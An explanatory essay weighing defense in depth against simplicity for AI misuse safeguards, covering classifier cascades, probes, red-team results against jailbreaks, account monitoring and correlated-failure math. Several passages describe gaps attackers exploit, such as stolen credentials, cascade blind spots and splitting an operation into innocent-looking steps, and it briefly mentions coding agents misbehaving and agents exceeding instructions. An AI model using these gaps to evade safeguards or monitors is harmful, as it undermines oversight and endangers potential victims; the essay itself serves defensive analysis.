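# When adding safeguard layers to an AI system helps, and when the added complexity costs more than it gives

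## What do "defense in depth" and "complexity is the enemy of security" each claim?

Defense in depth means placing several safeguards against the same danger, so that one stops what another lets through. Engineers apply it to nuclear plants, aircraft, laboratories and computer networks. Security engineers also say that complexity is the enemy of security, because every part added to a system brings new ways for the system to fail and makes the whole harder to check. The two principles can therefore support opposite decisions about whether to add a safeguard.

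Developers of AI systems often face this decision. A company that offers a large language model to the public may train the model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier (a model trained to label text as allowed or not allowed) on what users type and what the model writes back, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Each of these is a safeguard, or layer, and all the safeguards that act on the same request make up the stack. Developers commonly justify large stacks by appealing to defense in depth, so it matters exactly what that principle claims and under what conditions.

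### Defense in depth

Wellock (2016), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase "defense in depth" to the First World War, when the French and German armies tried to prevent breakthroughs with a deep system of connected trench lines and strong points. *Defense in depth*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, goes further back, to fortified cities whose successive barriers weakened and slowed attackers.

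Nuclear engineers then borrowed the metaphor. Wellock traces its nuclear use to the people responsible for the safety of the Manhattan Project's early plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. By 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had spelled out the reasoning in WASH-740, a report on major accidents at large reactors. NRC (2016) quotes the key passage, which says that even if a series of failures had destroyed the reactor core, the public would be safe "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". On this reasoning, harm requires every line of defense to fail. Adding a line can therefore make harm less likely or leave its likelihood unchanged, but cannot make it more likely, as long as the new line doesn't affect the existing ones.

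The international version of defence in depth came from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Engineers had long used the concept, according to Javier Yllera of the IAEA, but INSAG first described its five levels of protection in 1988. The group aimed to compensate for both human and mechanical failures, and it asked plant operators to protect the barriers as well as the public. The IAEA published INSAG's report on the subject, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, in 1996. In a later addendum, INSAG's chair still called defence in depth a fundamental principle for every type of nuclear installation. Under current IAEA guidance, the levels must also catch organizational and behavioural failures.

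Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) noted in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a study for the NRC, that people had not always used or defined "defense in depth" consistently. The glossary entry in the NRC's *Defense-in-depth* is about as good a definition as any. It describes multiple "independent and redundant" layers, arranged so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however robust.

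The key part of defense in depth is independence between the layers. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* defines defense in depth as several protections such that, if one fails, at least one other remains whose failure does not depend on the first. The same passage describes complete independence as only an objective, which engineers cannot always reach in every conceivable accident sequence, even in the field that did most to develop the idea.

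The best-known picture of defense in depth makes it easy to overlook whether the layers fail independently. The psychologist James Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a layer and each hole is a weakness in it. Usually the next slice covers a hole, but an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason meant to explain accidents, but people who use the picture to argue for one more layer tend to assume that the holes will rarely line up, as if they were placed at random in each slice. In real cheese, neighboring slices from one block have holes in nearly the same places. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may similarly tend to miss the same cases, which is called correlated failure.

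### Economy of mechanism

An older and more careful version of the maxim about complexity appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The paper sets out eight design principles for mechanisms that control who may use or change the information in a computer. The first is economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." University teachers still use the passage, and Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a set of slides for a computer security course, reproduces the original page.

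Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that simplicity is good advice for almost any design, but they had a particular reason for urging it on people who build protection. A mistake in the code that prints documents gets noticed when a page comes out wrong. But ordinary users never try improper paths, so a mistake that opens an unwanted path to other people's files goes unnoticed, and the system appears to work perfectly. Since normal use reveals almost nothing about flaws of this kind, someone has to look for them by reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which a person can do only if the mechanism is small.

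The reason for this is what Saltzer and Schroeder called the negative quality of the requirement. A protection mechanism has to prevent all unauthorized actions, and no number of successful tests can show that it does. They knew of no complete method for building a large general-purpose system without flaws. They reported that testers who deliberately tried to break into such systems had succeeded every time.

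A later article, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, reduces the principle to saying that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. That is true, but it omits Saltzer and Schroeder's more interesting argument, that mechanisms should be small because inspection might reveal flaws that everyday testing would not.

This is a problem for AI safeguards because nobody can read a trained classifier line by line and see which harmful requests it will let through, even when the classifier is tiny by the field's standards. A developer who keeps only one classifier has a simpler system, but still not one that a person can inspect in the 1975 sense. Simplicity can still mean fewer interactions between parts and fewer combinations to attack in testing, which are the benefits at the center of Schneier's version.

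### Complexity as the enemy

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the maxim its familiar wording in a short magazine column, *A Plea for Simplicity* (1999), where he argued that "the worst enemy of security is complexity".

Schneier started from much the same premise as Saltzer and Schroeder. Testers can check whether most products do what people buy them to do, but people buy a security product for what it prevents, and it can run smoothly for years while preventing much less than its owner believes. Schneier concluded that the only way to evaluate security is to analyze the system. Analysis gets harder as a system gains options, functions, interfaces and interactions, because its specification, design, implementation and use all become more complicated, and any of them may contain a weakness. Weaknesses can also arise from the way systems interact. Schneier's examples from the time include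 printer drivers that could compromise Windows NT and malicious attachments that passed through firewalls. Microsoft Word's designers had thought of it as a word processor, but it became a security problem once people could write viruses as Word macros.

His claim that no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw is too strong. The break-in exercises that Saltzer and Schroeder described reliably uncovered flaws, though testing cannot show that none remain.

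In *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec* (February 1999), Ferguson and Schneier reviewed a set of protocols that encrypt and authenticate internet traffic. They asked the reader to imagine a system with *n* options, each of which can take two values. Such a system has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of options that might interact unexpectedly, and 2ⁿ possible configurations. Ten options give 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations, twenty give 190 pairs and about a million configurations, and thirty give 435 pairs and about a billion configurations. Any interaction might hide a weakness, so they expected the number of weaknesses, and the work of looking for them, to grow much faster than the number of options.

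In IPsec, the reviewers' example, two machines that only wanted to authenticate a packet could choose among four options that differed little in function or speed. The reviewers recommended removing one of the two operating modes and one of the two protocols. They also wanted to make authentication compulsory in what remained, because they expected that many administrators, given the choice, would know they needed "encryption", turn on only that, and wrongly believe they were secure.

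Ferguson and Schneier acknowledged the most important limit of the counting argument, which is that many options never affect each other. If a clean interface separates two modules, so that neither depends on the settings inside the other, an analyst can study each one alone. Modular design can therefore greatly reduce a system's effective complexity without removing features, though they added that most real systems still have dependencies that cross module boundaries. They gave less weight to another objection, that options a reviewer considers redundant sometimes meet different needs, so deleting them leaves some users worse off.

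Twenty-five years after the column, Schneier and Vance (2025) restated the principle in *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*, an essay that also discusses two studies that apply it. They wrote that complex systems are both easier to attack and harder to secure than simpler ones. These are separate claims. A new safeguard might give attackers no new opening and still make the system harder to secure, because the same small team now has one more thing to configure, update and understand.

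### Where the two maxims collide

Standard guidance recommends both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists defense in depth and reduced complexity among the design principles in SP 800-160, its guide to engineering secure systems. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar pairing in 1975, when they recommended both economy of mechanism and separation of privilege, which means building a lock that needs two keys. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. When the two keys are held separately, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection.

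A mechanism can be small and still require two keys, because the second key adds very little machinery and only refuses access. Keeping a mechanism small conflicts with adding a second safeguard when that safeguard is large or does more than refuse access.

Ferguson and Schneier based part of their case on the idea that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, so the failure of any one part is enough to cause harm. Defense in depth assumes that several parts must all fail before harm occurs, as in the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor. Much of the disagreement between the two maxims is about whether a new part could cause harm by failing on its own or is another barrier that must fail along with the others.

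A real safeguard often adds both an "and" and an "or". Suppose a developer adds a second classifier to a stack. This adds an "and", because a harmful request must now get past two checks. It can also add an "or", meaning another way for the system to fail. Someone can misconfigure the new classifier, it processes text that an attacker wrote, and its outages may force a hurried choice between blocking everyone and checking no one. It can also change how people treat the first classifier. An engineer who is tired of complaints may loosen the original filter because there is now another one behind it. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued more broadly that redundancy can backfire in this sort of way. Whether the second classifier makes the stack safer depends on whether the extra check prevents more harm than the new failures cause, and neither maxim can settle that by itself.

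### Misses, joint misses and false refusals

Measuring the gain requires three terms, which a small invented example can define. A developer has two layers. Layer A checks what the user types, layer B checks what the model writes, and the stack blocks a request if either layer flags a problem. The developer sends 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, and records which ones each layer would have blocked on its own.

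A miss is a harmful request that a safeguard lets through, and a joint miss is one that every layer lets through. Suppose layer A misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests and layer B misses 200. If the layers fail independently, the developer can multiply the miss rates of 10% and 20% to get 2%, or 20 joint misses. Adding layer B would then cut the number of harmful requests that succeed from 100 to 20. But the separate miss rates are compatible with any number of joint misses from 0 to 100. If layer B misses everything that layer A misses, all 100 still get through. A developer who reads the Swiss cheese picture carelessly would assume 20 joint misses without measuring them.

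A false refusal is a legitimate request that gets no proper answer, whichever layer caused it. Suppose layer A wrongly blocks 100 of the 10,000 legitimate requests and layer B wrongly blocks 200. Together they wrongly block 200 requests if B's mistakes include all of A's, and 300 if their mistakes never overlap. In the bad case, then, adding layer B at least doubles the false refusals and prevents no additional harm.

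Some of these errors are also easier to notice than others. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point under another of their principles, fail-safe defaults. A mechanism that admits only what it recognizes as permitted tends to fail by refusing, and people soon complain, whereas one that admits everything except what it recognizes as forbidden tends to fail by letting something in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. A classifier for harmful requests is usually the second kind. Its false refusals annoy users, while its misses look like ordinary service. The developer will therefore learn about layer B's false refusals from daily traffic, but has to make a separate effort to measure its benefit.

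Besides a good measurement of joint misses, a developer needs assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A new layer could reduce joint misses but make the stack so complex that nobody can confidently predict how it will behave next month. A simple, separate layer that is easy to test might stop fewer requests and still give the developer better grounds for trusting the whole system. Under what conditions does adding a layer raise assurance?

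## Which safeguards do AI developers stack around a model, and how do they act on one request?

Layers A and B in the invented example each read a request and could block it. Some safeguards around real models never block anything and only choose which requests another layer examines. Others set how strict the rest of the stack is. How much a new safeguard helps depends on which of these jobs it does and which other layers it needs to work.

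*Building safeguards for Claude*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes layers that run from written policies and influence over training to real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its stack in the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the safety document it published with that model in April 2026. Both companies train their models to refuse some requests, screen conversations with a classifier that needs little computing power before using one that needs more, and look for patterns of misuse over time. OpenAI's first classifier detects the topic of the text, while the one in Anthropic's published design reads the model's internal state. OpenAI also loosens some restrictions on cybersecurity work for users whose identity it has verified.

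Suppose someone asks a model to find a flaw in a company's server software and write code that exploits it. A tester the company hired might type the same words as a criminal.

### Access tiers and input checks

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives businesses and security professionals who pass an identity check capabilities that OpenAI withholds from everyone else. The check depends only on who is asking, and its result changes what later layers do. For users outside the program, OpenAI's conversation monitor also blocks help with large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and with chaining several exploits together, but approved testers can get that help.

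The identity check adds a barrier for strangers, but a criminal who takes over an approved account gets past it and also faces a more lenient monitor. The risk is realistic, since Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials of business customers. OpenAI accepts the risk because defenders need many of the same capabilities as attackers. Its outside advisers said that much authorized vulnerability research should stay available if people do it on systems they own, on open-source software or in a lab.

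An input classifier reads the prompt before the model writes anything. It can stop a harmful request early, but it has to judge the request without knowing what the model would have answered. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) also used Anthropic's input classifier to catch prompts designed to get around the classifier on the model's output, so one purpose of an early layer can be to cover the weaknesses of a later one.

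### The model's own refusal, and probes

If the request gets past these checks, the model may still refuse it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorized or destructive actions, such as deploying malware or stealing passwords. The model can use the whole conversation to decide, and it can refuse the harmful part of a request while helping with the rest. Refusal doesn't depend on the earlier checks, but the attacker talks directly to the model. In OpenAI's tests on biological misuse, persistent experts got harmful answers from the model itself, and a separate classifier then identified the most serious cases.

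OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.5 would break its rules with no other safeguards in place. It took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labeled the replies automatically. About 0.056% were potential violations of the harassment policy. OpenAI expects a lower rate with the other safeguards in place, though it calls the method experimental and warns of significant biases.

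A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

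A probe needs little extra compute because it relies completely on the main model. For the same reason, a probe trained on one model's activations can't simply be moved to its successor, whereas a separate classifier that reads plain text can guard several models in turn.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented layer classifies the text of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues trained its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is permissible. Anthropic could then respond to a new threat by changing the rules and retraining. Their 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The output classifier ran while the model was still writing, so it could cut off an answer partway through.

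According to Cunningham and colleagues, the 2025 system required about 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real customers' requests, which limited its practical use. Further testing also showed that a harmful exchange can look harmless both to a classifier that reads only the question and to one that reads only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two checks with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

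Anthropic compared the designs by red-teaming them, which means having people attack them. The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. The test used eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

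The exchange classifier did better than the pair, but it cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to check the output. The researchers then cut the cost by screening all traffic with a cheaper check, first a small classifier and later a probe, and sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier.

| System | Compute, relative to the pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
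|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier plus output classifier | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence that one judgment beats two is decent but weaker than the table first suggests. At the pair's rate, 226,000 attempts would find about four vulnerabilities, and if attempts are independent, chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. The three later systems together make a stronger case, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the pair's rate. However, the classifiers guarded different Claude models across rounds, which the researchers think mattered little, and the questions and the rewards for attackers sometimes changed too.

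Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute, but that is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the pair. If the pair added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 system did, the final system would add less than 1%.

The final system's refusal rate was 0.05% in a December 2025 shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic alongside the live service. The old design's rate in 2025 was 0.38%, but the researchers' rebuilt version of it refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the new architecture. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

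### Two stages are not two barriers

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that scores high enough goes to the second stage. There, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gives its own score, and the system combines the two with weights of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier.

Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, and it differs from defense in depth. In the invented example, the stack blocked a request if either layer flagged it, so at most 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests got through. Suppose the developer turns the same two layers into a simple cascade, where layer A screens everything, layer B examines only what A flags, and only B can block. A harmful request now gets through if either layer misses it. Layer A misses 100 and layer B misses 200, so between 200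 and 300 get through, depending on how much their misses overlap. In return, the cascade refuses at most 100 of the 10,000 legitimate requests, instead of 200 to 300.

The second stage of a cascade mostly saves money and spares legitimate users from refusals. It can't catch what the first stage misses, so developers set the first stage to flag far more traffic than they would want to refuse. In the two-classifier version, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the small classifier caught the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples. At that threshold, it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which would be far too much to refuse but is acceptable for a screen.

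OpenAI's conversation monitor for cybersecurity is also a cascade. A fast classifier checks whether the text relates to cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, identifies the response's threat category and blocks the response if that category is high-risk. Recognizing a topic is probably easier for a small classifier than recognizing an attack. But a topic filter sends every legitimate question about network security to the second stage, so it saves less money when many customers work in that field.

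The second stage of Anthropic's cascade also helps because it works from different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks. The probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

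### What happens after a flag

When a classifier flags our request for exploit code, the developer can block the answer or use fallback routing, which sends the request to a less capable model and returns that model's answer. The weaker model's own refusal training still applies. A criminal who triggers the flag gets no more than the weaker model can provide, and the hired tester may still get something useful.

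Fallback routing acts only on requests that the classifier flags, so a request the classifier misses still goes to the stronger model. Routing can reduce misses indirectly, because a wrong flag does less harm to the user, so the developer can flag more requests. How much harm a wrong flag does depends on the task. The weaker model may explain a common type of flaw nearly as well, but it may fail at a long job that needs the stronger model, which for the user amounts to a false refusal.

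### Accounts, bans and human reviewers

OpenAI also tracks each account's activity over time. When an account crosses certain monitoring thresholds, OpenAI may send it to an automated review and sometimes to a person. The reviewers consider signs of malicious intent and whether the requests are escalating. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, make blocking stricter, suggest that the user apply for Trusted Access, withdraw some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

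OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where attackers and defenders do similar things. Account enforcement also relies heavily on the layers before it. If the monitors never flag an attacker's requests, the account may never reach a threshold for enforcement. A ban is also of little use if the same person can easily open another account.

Human reviewers have the same problem, and OpenAI has measured it in a related case, a monitor that checks the company's own coding agents for misbehavior. The monitor rates each transcript's severity from 0 to 4, and people mainly review those rated 3 or 4. OpenAI's researchers took 21 real transcripts that they had rated 3 themselves and ran the monitor ten times on each. It rated them 3 or higher in 97.6% of runs.

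They then removed the description of each kind of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, to simulate a kind that nobody had foreseen. About 95% of the severity-3 cases still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3, so most would have fallen below the level that people mainly review. Human review therefore depends on how well the monitor rates cases, and OpenAI says it is building further stages to bring unusual low-rated cases to people's attention.

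### Monitoring across requests

An attacker can split an operation into steps that each look innocent, so a classifier that reads one exchange at a time may have little to flag. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one such operation, which Anthropic documented in September. The operation targeted roughly 50 organizations, and an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

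Finding the pattern requires storing the requests. Many businesses had zero data retention, under which the provider analyzes prompts and answers and then discards them. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, and began keeping the data for 30 days. It then deletes the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses often couldn't accept these terms. Anthropic argues that detection needs data from "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company did not argue that 30 days is the right period.

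Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt to keep this layer without storing the data itself. Anthropic announced it on September 1, 2026 and opened a public beta on November 23. The customer stores the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review anything. Anthropic still wants a person to check the flags, because human reviewers can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but customers insisted on using their own reviewers.

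Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, says in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep the data for 30 days. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the data. When the software finds a possible problem, Anthropic gets an alert but not the data behind it.

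In the beta, each alert is called a "Safety Case". Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* reports that it lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, and that the customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both accounts can be true if the team looks up the conversation somewhere else, for example in the customer's own logs. A customer without such logs might have little to check an alert against.

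The real-time safeguards stay on alongside the new layer. Exame reports that the new layer applies to requests through Anthropic's Messages API, the interface software uses to send requests to Claude, but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch processing results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. An attacker who moved work among these features might leave only part of the pattern in the stored records.

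This arrangement divides one safeguard among several organizations. Anthropic designs the monitoring, the customer stores the data and staffs the alert queue, and the cloud provider operates the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud. Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. Ferguson and Schneier's method would count these three yes-or-no options as eight configurations, although the options may well interact less than those they found in IPsec.

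Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a similar layer, "Private Safety Processing", with early customers. It looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. The data can stay with the customer, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys that the customer controls.

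In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use". "Preventing" overstates what the part that looks across requests does, because it raises an alert about requests the model may already have answered, and someone then has to act. These alerts work best when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen login or an agent that goes beyond its instructions, because the customer wants to stop the misuse as much as Anthropic does. If the customer or an insider on its security team is responsible, the alert goes to the wrong people. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the conversation.

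## How much does each added layer reduce the chance of a miss?

The simplest estimate comes from the product rule. If layers fail independently, each new layer multiplies the remaining misses by its own miss rate, so layers A and B, with miss rates of 10% and 20%, have a joint miss rate of 2%. Five independent layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in 100,000.

Failures are rarely independent, so what a new layer adds depends on how much its misses overlap with those of the existing layers. If components did fail independently, engineers could make arbitrarily reliable systems from arbitrarily unreliable parts, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) observed in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on building reliable systems from several different programs.

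### The exact formula for two layers

Let p₁ and p₂ be the separate miss rates of two layers, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if knowing that one layer missed a request gives no information about the other. It is 1 if both layers miss exactly the same requests, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

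The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each harmful request scores 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that catches it. The average product of the two layers' scores is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that average gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the correlation. Rearranging gives the formula, which is exact for any two layers. The p₁p₂ part is the product rule, and the rest corrects for correlated failure.

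Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.43, the value implied by the counts in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) for two language models that checked the same list of actions. The product rule predicts a joint miss rate of 1%, but the formula gives 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487, or about 4.9%. The second layer therefore cuts misses roughly in half instead of by a factor of ten. Halving the first layer's miss rate would have helped about as much.

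For layers A and B, a correlation of 0.43 would give about 72 joint misses in 1,000 harmful requests, instead of the 20 expected if their misses were independent. Because the layers have unequal miss rates, the correlation can't go above 0.67, where B misses all 100 of the requests that A misses. It can't go below −0.17, where they have no misses in common.

Correlation matters more as the layers get better:

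| Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate at a correlation of 0.43 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.9% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.44% | 44 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.043% | 431 |

When both layers have the same small miss rate, the product term shrinks with the square of that rate, but the correlation term shrinks only in proportion to it. With the correlation fixed at 0.43, the second layer therefore misses about 43% of what the first one misses, however small that rate gets. A real correlation would probably not stay at 0.43 while the layers improved a hundredfold, so the table shows how far off the product rule can be but doesn't predict how any particular stack will perform.

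The formula also can't replace measurement. To find the correlation, a developer has to run both layers on the same harmful requests and count how many both miss, which already gives the joint miss rate. The correlation is mainly useful for comparing pairs of layers and for planning before the second layer exists. It also depends on the type of request, so the same two layers may have a correlation near zero on requests about malware and a high one on requests about biological weapons.

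### Why separately built layers fail together

Much of the theory comes from arguments about software in the 1980s. Engineers wanted computers in aircraft and nuclear plants to keep working despite programming mistakes. Running one program on three machines doesn't help, since all three copies contain the same mistake. Supporters of N-version programming proposed having separate teams write the program from the same requirements, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. They expected the versions to fail independently because the teams had worked independently.

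In a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee showed why that doesn't follow. They considered all the programs that programmers might have written for a job, and defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that would fail on input x. Littlewood and colleagues call this the difficulty of the input. For a safeguard, θ(x) would be the share of classifiers a developer might plausibly have trained that would miss the harmful request x.

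Suppose the developer draws two classifiers from this pool, independently. On one particular request, each classifier has a probability θ(x) of missing it, so the probability that both do is θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all harmful requests. Since the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

joint miss rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

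The mean difficulty is the average miss rate of a single classifier, so the product rule predicts that two classifiers will both miss at a rate equal to its square. The actual rate is higher by the variance in difficulty, so the product rule is too optimistic whenever some requests are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved that software versions fail independently only if every input that can come up is equally difficult. The argument applies even if the two teams share no code, data or staff.

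Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, 900 are easy to recognize and 100 are hard. Each classifier misses one in thirty of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, for a total of 30 + 70 = 100 misses, or 10%. If two classifiers' errors are independent within each group, both miss one easy request (900 × 1/30 × 1/30) and 49 hard ones (100 × 0.7 × 0.7). That makes 50 joint misses, compared with 10 under the product rule. The correlation between their misses is 0.44, although neither classifier influences the other.

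Adding more classifiers of the same kind helps less and less. A third reduces joint misses to about 34, and a fourth to about 24, because nearly all the misses left after two layers are hard requests, and each new classifier catches only 30% of those. Under the product rule, we would expect one joint miss after three layers and 0.1 after four.

Littlewood and colleagues give a more extreme example with five possible inputs, where a single program fails on 0.58% of what it receives. The product rule predicts that a pair will fail on about 0.003%, but the average pair fails on 0.37%.

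*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to layers built by different methods. Each input now has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case the layers miss the same input less often than independent layers would. This gives developers a reason to deliberately use different methods, rather than have different people use the same one.

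Suppose the second layer in the example is a list of rules that misses 10% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones. Then 3 easy requests and 7 hard ones get past both the classifier and the rules. The total of 10 matches the product rule's prediction because the rules miss easy and hard requests at the same rate. If all of the rules' misses fell among the easy requests, the expected number of joint misses would be only about 3.

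A different method can still be a bad choice if it is much less reliable. Suppose the rules miss 60% of every kind of request. The joint misses then come to 60, compared with 50 for two similar classifiers. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a very different but unreliable method may be a worse addition than a second copy of the best method, while two mediocre methods that differ a lot may beat two good ones that are similar. They also warn that a developer seldom knows the difficulties well enough to work out in advance which pair is better. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one set of experimental data, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived and see no way, at present, to justify assuming one in a real application.

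Layers can also fail together because they share a flaw or a dependency. Two classifiers trained from the same written rules may both miss a kind of harm that the rules leave out, and two that run on the same server both go down when it fails. Reliability engineers describe such common causes with the beta factor, which Yang defines as the conditional probability that a common cause makes the other channels fail too. In the simplest version, a share β of each layer's misses has a cause that affects both layers, and the rest are independent. The joint miss rate is then roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p at 10% and β at 0.43, this gives 4.6%. The correlation formula gives a similar 4.9% because, for small miss rates, β and the correlation both describe the fraction of one layer's misses that the other shares.

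However, the two explanations call for different remedies. If the layers share a faulty part, the developer can separate them. If the requests are hard, separating the layers won't help, and the developer needs a layer for which those requests are easy.

### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million more tests and compared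 the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected from their separate failure rates if the programs had failed independently. That gap is about 100 standard deviations, which rules out chance. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

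The programmers' accounts fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were very similar. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not always in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Having the same kind of teacher doesn't explain this, since the common faults the researchers analyzed all involved programs from both universities.

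Versions with the same fault did not always fail on the same tests. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version that had it, but it made more than one version fail on the same test only eight times. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and all 37 were on tests that the first version also failed. Finding a common fault in the programs would therefore not have been enough to predict how often they failed together.

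The extra versions still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson formed every possible group of three versions and took the majority answer, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average would not reassure someone relying on a particular group.

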